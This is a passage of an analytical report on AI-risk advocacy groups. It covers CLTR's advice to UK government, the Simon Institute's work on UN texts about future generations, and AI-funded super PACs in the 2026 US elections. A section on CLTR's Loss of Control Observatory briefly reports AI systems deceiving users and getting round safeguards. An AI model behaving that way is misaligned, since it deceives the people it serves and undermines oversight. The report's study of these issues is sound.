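Its best-known early publication, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), appeared on 2 June 2021, when Covid had made the case for preparation unusually clear. *Future Proof* called for Britain to transform its resilience to extreme risks, including engineered diseases, leaks from high-security laboratories and the misuse of AI. The first author, Toby Ord, is an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk. The report also rated the government's attention to these threats and gave a costed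 plan for the coming spending review, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Ord worked. A costed plan is useful to Treasury officials, and the Center for AI Policy was slow to produce one for its model bill.

Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) is named after a post found in many large companies. These companies often divide risk management into "three lines". The managers who run an activity deal with its risks, a separate risk office checks their work, and independent auditors check both. In government, departments would form the first line and a chief risk officer would lead the second. CLTR was still recommending this kind of structure to Labour in the spring of 2024, so the government had evidently not fully adopted it by then.

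### Advice to departments and what government adopted

Between March and May 2024, CLTR advised the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on frontier AI regulation, wrote it a brief on how developers should manage risk, and sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft risk assessments. It also gave evidence to a House of Lords committee and joined a discussion with the technology secretary. CLTR says it gives government the "extra hands" it needs. This is close to Hall and Deardorff's description of lobbying, except that CLTR helps civil servants instead of legislators. Unlike a Horizon fellow, a CLTR adviser can openly recommend a policy.

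The table compares what CLTR and Hilton report with what the government has published or told Parliament.

| Subject | CLTR's or Hilton's account | Government record | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| National risk assessment | Hilton recommended a review, with CLTR's support | Promise of a review, March 2021 | Fairly strong, because an official thanked Hilton in writing |
| Slow-moving risks | CLTR commented on draft assessments in early 2024 | Analysis of 26 chronic risks, July 2025 | Moderate for the contents, weak for the decision to publish |
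| Responsibility for risk | CLTR briefed Labour on the three-lines model in early 2024 | New committee of ministers for resilience, July 2024 | Weak |
| Loss of control of AI | CLTR advised the technology department on frontier AI | Loss-of-control scenarios in the department's AI risk register, confirmed in February 2026 | Unclear |

A chronic risk, such as an ageing population, develops slowly or continues for years, unlike an acute risk such as a flood. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) was its first separate assessment of medium- and long-term risks, and its seven themes include biosecurity and technology. This is close to what CLTR wanted, but CLTR commented on drafts that officials had already written, so it may have improved the analysis without causing the government to produce it.

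The link to the new committee is weaker, because a single committee of ministers is not a three-line system. The UK Government presents the committee as part of its response to the public inquiry into Covid, which had asked for a simpler structure. Governments also find it much harder to ignore a statutory inquiry into a national disaster than advice from a think tank.

CLTR's influence on AI policy is harder to judge. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that the technology department's register includes cases in which people lose control of AI. CLTR had advised that department for years, but so had companies, academics and the government's own AI Security Institute.

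CLTR has probably had the most influence where officials had already decided to act but lacked time or specialist knowledge, as Hall and Deardorff would expect. This also makes its influence hard to see from outside, because departments seldom record who contributed which sentence.

Hilton counts the creation of the House of Lords committee on risk among the APPG's successes. According to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, the committee argued that government should spend less effort on forecasting separate disasters and build a general ability to cope with any of them. CLTR also uses the word "resilience", but much of its work concerns two particular sources of danger, AI and biotechnology. General resilience works well against floods and power cuts, but it would help less in a disaster that overwhelmed every emergency service at once, which is a reason to keep some specialists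 on particular threats.

### CLTR's turn towards AI

CLTR's website gives four examples of the risks it works on, all of which involve AI at least in part: pandemics, including those engineered with AI; the transfer of important decisions to AI; threats from AI to democracies; and accidents with AI in critical infrastructure. It lists nuclear war and extreme climate change as outside its current focus. The shift toward AI was visible by spring 2024, when four of the five activities CLTR reported under biosecurity, apart from hiring, also concerned AI.

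Some of this work goes well beyond general resilience and deals specifically with AI. CLTR wrote *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for policymakers, with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. In September 2025 CLTR published a study of how Britain would handle an AI emergency. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes its finding that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Six months later MPs working with ControlAI proposed an amendment that would give the government such powers.

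CLTR also runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of AI systems that deceive their users or get round safeguards. It recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

The rise may be real, but it is less alarming than it sounds because the observatory relies on what users post on X. The count also goes up when more people use AI agents or when news of one incident prompts others to share theirs. If the number of users rose by 30% in a month and each became 50% more likely to post about a problem, reports would almost double with no change in the AI systems. It would help to divide the number of cases by an estimate of use and to check a random sample of the cases.

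The AI Security Institute pays for the observatory. This gives CLTR income from outside philanthropy and easier access to officials, since a warning from the same institute helped persuade Andy Burnham to act. But CLTR is also advising a government that funds some of its work, which may make it hesitate to criticise ministers, although it had already published its blunt finding on emergency powers.

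### How a small institute gets a hearing at the United Nations

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded the Simon Institute in 2021 and named it after Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who studied how people and organisations with limited attention make decisions. The institute's own audience has very limited attention, because many of the UN's 193 member states send only a handful of diplomats to Geneva or New York to cover everything from fisheries to disarmament.

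Those small missions are where an outside institute can be most useful, because their governments, unlike those of large countries, may have no one who can explain what a clause on AI would mean. The Simon Institute offers training and briefings, and there are always new diplomats to teach because they change posts every few years. Diplomats who have attended a course also know they can call the institute when they receive a draft.

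The institute can then suggest text. In a typical UN negotiation, two ambassadors act as "co-facilitators" and circulate a first version, called the zero draft. States propose changes, and the ambassadors issue revised versions until no state objects strongly enough to block agreement. Outsiders have no vote, but a busy diplomat can use a well-written sentence with a respectable source, and a phrase that enters an early draft is easier to defend than one proposed in the last week.

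The largest recent opportunity was the Summit of the Future, held in New York in September 2024. The UN secretary-general had proposed it in 2021, along with a declaration on future generations and a special envoy for them. Brian and Hilton, who had spoken to UN staff that June, rated their influence on those proposals as negligible.

The Simon Institute worked in coalitions. In September 2023 one of its staff, Malou Estier, contributed to *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Salinas Leyva and colleagues, 2023), a memo for ministers who were preparing the summit. The other contributors came from Oxford University, the UN Foundation, an African partnership for future generations and several other bodies. A diplomatic mission that had never heard of the Simon Institute would probably recognise at least one of these organisations.

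The institute also joined a submission on the summit's main text, the Pact for the Future, with partners including the International Chamber of Commerce. In the submission, published by Future of Climate Cooperation, the institute and its partners first asked states to define future generations as distinct from youth. They suggested a definition from the Maastricht Principles, a statement on the human rights of future generations: generations that "do not yet exist but will exist".

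This matters because a government could otherwise keep a promise to future generations by setting up a youth council. Young people can speak for themselves, and they don't necessarily care more than their parents do about people who will be alive in 2200.

### From the Pact to a panel on AI

The co-facilitators issued the Declaration's zero draft on 26 March 2024, and leaders adopted the final text six months later. In June, *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1* (Surasky, 2024) reported complaints that the summit's negotiations were the least participatory and transparent of any UN conference in 30 years. Surasky considered the revised draft far below expectations. When talks are closed, friendly missions are more valuable to an outside group, because somebody in the room has to propose its text.

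The coalition got the definition it wanted. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) describes future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist", wording that was already in the second revised draft (United Nations' *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations*). The match is good evidence that the idea succeeded, but weaker evidence of the Simon Institute's own influence, since the Maastricht Principles were public and the submission had many signatories.

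The Declaration is not binding, but according to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*, states formally acknowledged the need to consider future people's rights. In practice, the distinction between future people and the young soon faded. The Stimson Center (2024) reported that participants in discussions that December about how to carry out the Declaration worried that governments excluded indigenous and young people. This concern is reasonable, but it is about people alive today rather than future people.

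The summit led to specific institutions for AI. The Declaration's zero draft had discussed new technologies in general terms and referred to the Global Digital Compact for details (United Nations (2024)). The Compact, the Pact's other annex, called for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, with 40 members on the panel and the first dialogue scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva, where the Simon Institute is based.

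The panel has since published a brief called *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. This gives diplomats from small missions a UN source on a danger they might previously have heard about only from campaigners. Many governments and a UN advisory body had also wanted a panel, so the Simon Institute can claim at most a small share of the credit. The panel could also make some of the institute's work less necessary, because missions can now consult 40 official scientists about the technology. They may still want help turning a scientific finding into a clause.

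### Two audiences and two vocabularies

CLTR and the Simon Institute both use words their audiences already trust. Covid gave resilience a place in British government, with plans, budgets and eventually a committee of ministers. The UK Government (2026) says in its progress report that resilience must be "front and centre" in national security. At the UN, states have made promises to future generations since at least the Rio Declaration of 1992. A diplomat can therefore talk about people in the distant future without seeming eccentric, while a British official who did so might be asked to focus on more immediate concerns.

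The difference in language affects how much each organisation reveals about its motives. The Simon Institute has long-term governance in its name, and it joined others in asking the UN for a definition that covers only people who don't yet exist. CLTR's website lists "some of the ideas of effective altruism" among its inspirations, alongside companies' risk management methods and concern for disaster victims. That is an honest disclosure, but a civil servant who read only CLTR's policy briefs could miss it.

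If a biosecurity measure benefits people alive today enough to justify its cost, an adviser's views about the far future are no reason to reject it. Those views matter more when an office chooses which subjects to work on, such as whether to assign its next three analysts to AI or heatwaves.

Both institutes have good reason to work on AI whatever they believe about distant generations, because governments now ask about it and donors fund it. CLTR's shift towards AI is better documented than the Simon Institute's. The new UN panel and dialogue also encourage work on AI. But an institute that works only on AI competes with AVERI, ControlAI and many others, while far fewer groups know how a national risk register works or how to get a definition through a UN negotiation. Those skills apply to AI as well as to pandemics, so CLTR and the Simon Institute can meet the demand for AI work and still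 use the expertise that distinguishes them.

### Whether advocates for the future speak for themselves

Anyone can claim that future people would agree with them, because future people cannot respond. Jones and colleagues note that British politicians justified cuts in public spending after 2010 by saying that today's voters owed them to future citizens, who would inherit the debt. A campaigner for more spending on clean energy can appeal to the same citizens.

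For example, while Hilton ran the parliamentary group's secretariat, the group worked on long-term decisions, national risks and pandemics, which interested him. When Baylon took over, it moved to defence, Ukraine and scenario planning, which matched her background, although the interests of future generations had not changed. Hilton says that both agendas also followed the interests of the group's members, but he accepts that the change of staff had a big effect and that effective altruist donors may for a while have paid for work outside their own interests.

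One reply is that people often speak for those who can't, as parents and courts do for small children. The comparison helps only partly, because a child may grow up and object, while the people of 2200 will never be able to confront someone who misrepresents them today.

A stronger reply is that some interests of future people are easy to guess. Whatever they believe, nearly all of them will want clean air and protection from engineered diseases. Their interests are harder to judge when a policy would also harm them. A long pause in AI development might protect them from a catastrophe but also delay medicines that would have saved many of their lives. Two sincere advocates could disagree about whether the protection justifies the delay, and appealing to future people would not settle the disagreement.

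Institutions can limit the damage from a mistaken or self-interested advocate. Finland's committee consists of elected members from every party, and its advice does not bind the government. The APPG and the School of International Futures tested FutureCheck, in which ordinary citizens looked for the long-term effects of proposed laws and suggested questions for parliamentarians. A varied group of citizens, though they have their own interests, is less likely to share one employee's favourite subject. The philosopher Rupert Read went further and proposed that citizens chosen by lot should be able to veto laws that threaten future people's basic needs. Jones and colleagues rejected this, partly because bodies with a veto had not lasted.

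CLTR largely avoids the objection because it asks ministers to protect the public from extreme risks and seldom claims to represent future people. The Simon Institute is more exposed to it, but states decide what goes into a UN text, and any of them can object. A small group's claim to speak for future people is most doubtful when the group chooses its own subjects and answers only to its donors. Such a group could at least publish how it chose its subjects and which ones it rejected.

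## Leading the Future and Public First: spending on elections

Leading the Future and Public First are networks of super PACs that spent money to influence the 2026 congressional elections, whereas CLTR and the Simon Institute advise whoever holds office. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from technology investors and the president of OpenAI. It supports light federal rules that override state laws. Public First began a few months later to counter it. Public First's leaders are former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat who also runs ARI.

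The networks disagree less than their spending suggests. Both accept some regulation and want to protect children online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). They mainly disagree over pre-emption, which Public First has fought. Even so, Carson told CNBC that pre-emption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed comprehensive rules.

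### Two networks with the same structure

The table draws on Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a campaign finance tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, and on Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

| Part | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
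| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Non-profit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending for or against candidates | $37.6 million | About $26.4 million by the two party arms |

Separate arms let a network support candidates in both parties. A Republican in a close primary would not want help from a committee that was also advertising for Democrats. In October, Leading the Future added a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres.

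Four people gave $75 million of the about $81 million that Leading the Future has reported raising. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. But in April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Pledges and the undisclosed income of Build American AI may explain the difference. The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

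The non-profit Build American AI runs advertisements about policy. It planned to spend at least $10 million on a campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. The other non-profit, Public First Action, also pays for most of its network's election work. By the end of September it had supplied about $23 million of the $29 million that the two party arms had raised, according to Transformer's tracker and its page on the Republican arm, *Defending Our Values PAC*. Outsiders therefore can't tell who gave about 80% of that money.

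### The crypto model

Both networks follow the example of Fairshake, a group of super PACs that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a model in which an industry builds an enormous fund, uses it to punish candidates who want unwelcome regulation, and gives money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Fairshake's most prominent target was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Crypto groups spent $40 million on his race, he lost, and Fairshake took the credit. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency with a fixed value.

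The model is meant to influence legislators whom the network never attacks. Suppose a congresswoman is considering sponsoring an AI bill. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the bill would make her a target, and that an attack would lower her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring it would then lower her overall chance of re-election by two points, so she may prefer to work on something else. The network pays only for the attacks it makes, but one frightening attack can affect hundreds of offices.

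The threat weakens if attacks are rare and disappears if they do no harm. Public First tries to reduce the harm by promising to pay to defend those who are attacked. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Carson said that no elected official "will stand alone" after backing AI safeguards.

The advertisements seldom mention AI. They focus on immigration, President Trump and health care, according to Particle News. The committees' names don't show voters the connection to AI either. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven Texas candidates, under names such as Defending Our Values.

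This makes sense given what voters think. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other. An NBC News poll found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. An advertisement praising light regulation would therefore take the unpopular side of an issue that few people vote on. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both polls and quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, as saying the spending was partly "about sending a signal to other politicians".

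Politicians can look up who paid for an advertisement and work out why. But voters who respond to an advertisement about immigration have not expressed a view on AI, so a victory won this way is not evidence that the public supports either network's policy.

### New York's 12th district

The largest test came in a Democratic primary in Manhattan on 23 June 2026. One candidate, State Assembly member Alex Bores, wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety and reporting by frontier AI developers. Before it became law, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting rules and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's SB 53. Leading the Future supports the final version, but CNBC reports that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger one.

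Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025. Weigel (2025) writes in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far from the front of a crowded field at the time and that the attack boosted his campaign. By the primary, Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million against him and Public First had spent about $15 million for him.

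Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million. Sledge's lower figure covers only the two networks, while Rogelberg's higher one includes $19 million from several groups that supported Bores. By any of these counts, more AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him.

Bores finished second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million into supporting him. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, but WYSU (2026), a public radio station, noted that the industry did not target him in the same way. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies involved that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you".

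Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores but did not celebrate when he lost. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who supports stricter rules, took the silence as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible for the loss. He told Axios that a backlash had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). An article that Encode republished quotes a person familiar with the network's strategy who thought the network was unlikely to run such a negative campaign against anyone else.

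The backlash is plausible because the attacks made a little-known candidate famous. Public First's $15 million did too, so nobody can say how much of his rise came from the attacks. The attacks may even have lost him votes that the friendly advertising won back.

Leading the Future gained very little if judged by how the district's new representative is likely to vote on AI. It may have gained more if Hall and Deardorff are right that legislators influence a bill mainly by working on it. Bores had written a frontier AI law and would probably have spent much of his time in Congress on another. Lasher may vote the same way but spend most of his time on housing or schools.

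Public First lost more clearly. Kovacevich thought the group had wanted to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". The $15 million would have funded the Center for AI Policy for nine years at its 2025 budget, though campaign donors will not necessarily fund a lobbying group.

The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto industry's election strategy does not work for AI. One likely reason is that few voters had strong feelings about crypto regulation in 2024. But many already distrusted AI, so a candidate could gain support by telling them who was attacking him.

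### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). White counts $50.2 million of this as help for Democrats and $28.8 million as help for Republicans. The Democratic figure appears to include the $8 million spent against Bores, since that money helped the other Democrats in his primary. AI money also went into some state elections (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

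After New York, the industry's network mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

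Leading the Future spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a South Carolina Senate seat, across the primary runoff and the general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Hashim (2026) largely agreed in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writing that safety groups had "won big" and that members of Congress would now fear the industry less. White (2026) observed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto and AI industries' own statements gave little sign of a defeat. Leading the Future had said after the June primary that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart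 guardrails". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said more bluntly in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The next table lists the races with AI money that *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) described and counted as decided the morning after the election. The South Carolina figure is the later total.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
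| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for the Republican, including an Alliance for a Better Future advertisement | Democrat |
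| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for the Republican in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for the Republican in his primary | Republican |

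Democrats won eight of the nine races, regardless of which candidate the AI money supported. In the ninth, in Nebraska, the Republican beat an independent. The candidates' parties were a better predictor of these results than which AI group had paid.

Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans that night, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). This swing probably explains Leading the Future's loss in South Carolina and Public First's win in Colorado better than anything either network did. Public First also left out its own candidate's loss in Alabama when it described a "crushing blow".

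The Alliance for a Better Future did worst, with all four of its Senate candidates in the table losing. Its Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit", even though the group itself favours regulation.

### How to discount a win rate

Election committees like to publish the share of their candidates who won. After the election Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White sorted its contests by how close they had looked beforehand, and counted one race fewer:

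| Fairshake's contests in 2026 | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |

The headline win rate mainly reflects how many favourites Fairshake backed, and a group can raise it cheaply by backing more. If Fairshake had entered only the 18 competitive contests, its win rate would have been 56%. Adding 26 safe races at $150,000 each would have raised it to 82% for $3.9 million, without changing any result. Crypto committees did make nearly identical purchases of about $150,000 each in 26 seats.

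Even winning 10 of 18 races is weak evidence that the money helped, because a group that picked sides by coin toss in 18 evenly matched races would win 10 or more about 41% of the time. White also weighted the results by spending and found that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had backed losing candidates. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general election races.

By CNBC's count in early July, candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of their 26 primaries held so far (96%), and those backed by Public First had won 10 of 11 (91%). Kovacevich said that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win, so these rates are weak evidence that the groups' support made a difference.

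The results look different when weighted by spending. Public First lost only one of those 11 primaries, but the losing candidate, Bores, received between half and three-fifths of everything the network's party arms spent on candidates all year. Leading the Future spent about $7 million, or 19% of its total, on three candidates who lost at some stage: Graham, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. How well Leading the Future did depends mostly on how one judges the $8.2 million it spent against Bores. That spending succeeded if the aim was to keep him out of Congress, but failed if the aim was to elect someone less inclined to regulate or to scare other politicians away from supporting regulation.

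Comparing results with forecasts made before a network starts to spend would be a fairer test. If ten supported candidates have forecast chances that add up to six wins and eight of them win, that is two more wins than forecast. A national swing could still account for both, so the comparison should also include similar candidates whom the network did not support.

### What the money bought

The most visible effect of the spending was attention. Bores told The Intercept that the money had made AI a more prominent issue, and a state legislator's primary campaign became national news. Leading the Future would presumably have preferred less attention. But voters had other reasons to care more about AI, including new data centres and fear for jobs, and most of the advertisements were not about AI.

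Deterrence is much harder to measure, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record of that decision. Some Democrats seem to have felt the threat. Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* includes the remark that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". But members of Congress have kept introducing AI bills, and nearly all of Leading the Future's negative spending targeted one man. A sponsor of an AI bill who looked at that record would think she was quite unlikely to be attacked.

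The crypto industry's experience in Ohio should also reassure her. Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026, and this time he won, although crypto groups spent $64 million on the race, far more than in 2024. Since the candidate and the state were the same, the different result suggests that the national mood mattered more than the money in 2026, and perhaps in 2024. Grigera Naón (2026) wrote in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that the losses upended what had seemed "a reliable formula for turning money into political power".

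The threat may still be credible, because Leading the Future has $20 million left and donors who can replace what it spent. Few people vote in primaries, so advertising can matter more there than in November. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of it backing winners. The next election may also lack a Democratic wave to protect the candidates Leading the Future targets.

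Spending in safe seats makes most sense as a way to get access. Across crypto and AI, contests with a near-certain winner made up 61% of the races but only 18% of the money. Leading the Future spent about $1 million each on several Democrats, including Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle of New York. A candidate who would have won anyway may still feel grateful, and will at least know who the donor was. This resembles Cotton's model, in which politicians hear first from the groups that contribute most. But American legislators generally don't have to disclose their meetings, so outsiders can't check whether donors got more meetings.

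Neither network has yet obtained the federal law it wants. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with government approval for the most powerful models and narrower pre-emption. If he is right, the main cause will be the size of the Democratic majorities. The president could still veto the bill.

The industry's clearest policy gain came before most of the spending, when Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in late 2025. Leading the Future had already announced its fund and named Bores as a target. There is no public evidence that these announcements influenced her, and companies were also using ordinary lobbying to oppose the stronger version.

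### Company money and safety advocacy

Public First advocates regulating AI companies and takes money from one of them, Anthropic. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on condition that the group spend none of it on helping or opposing candidates at any level of government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which may spend it on campaigns (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026)). Anthropic has also set up a committee through which each employee can give up to $5,000 a year to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

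Critics can object that Anthropic, as a large developer, has a commercial interest in the details of regulation. It already does much of what safety laws require, so complying may cost it less than it costs its competitors. Kovacevich also argues that Leading the Future, which Public First exists to resist, might never have formed if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. But he speaks for other technology companies, and the industry had reason to organise against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act regardless of who supported them.

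Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action cannot be used to influence elections, but they can raise the amount of other donors' money that the group may spend on them. A 501(c)(4) may not make election work its primary activity, which in practice has usually meant less than half of its spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. At the end of June, Public First Action had raised about $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. If it spent everything, it could put almost $40 million into elections. Without Anthropic's money, it would have had $60 million and a limit of $30 million, so the money raised the limit by up to $10 million.

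Public First Action had passed about $23 million to its party arms by September, which is below either limit, so the higher limit may not have mattered in 2026. Transformer warns that the real limit could be much lower than half.

Public First's best reply is that its opponents have more money. At the end of June, its lead super PAC had less than $500,000, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million even after giving $10 million to each of its two party arms (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*). Legislators who fear an attack need to know that someone will help them, and few donors outside the AI industry have both the money and the interest to do so. The rules Public First supports would also bind Anthropic. Employees of Google and OpenAI have donated too, which is hard to explain if the network serves one company's commercial interests.

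These replies make corruption unlikely, but they do not remove the political damage. Lasher rebuked "two big AI companies" together, although Anthropic had barred its gift from elections and Leading the Future's OpenAI-linked money came from Brockman and his wife personally. Voters and politicians evidently do not make such distinctions. The network's claim to defend the public against the AI industry is less convincing when its opponents, and even the winner of its most expensive race, can describe the contest as a quarrel between two companies.

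The best evidence that Public First is independent of Anthropic would be a disagreement between them. For example, Public First could support a candidate who had sponsored a bill that Anthropic opposed, such as one with strict liability or a power to block releases. Until that happens, outsiders have to judge Public First's independence by what they know about its funding, and Public First Action does not name its donors.
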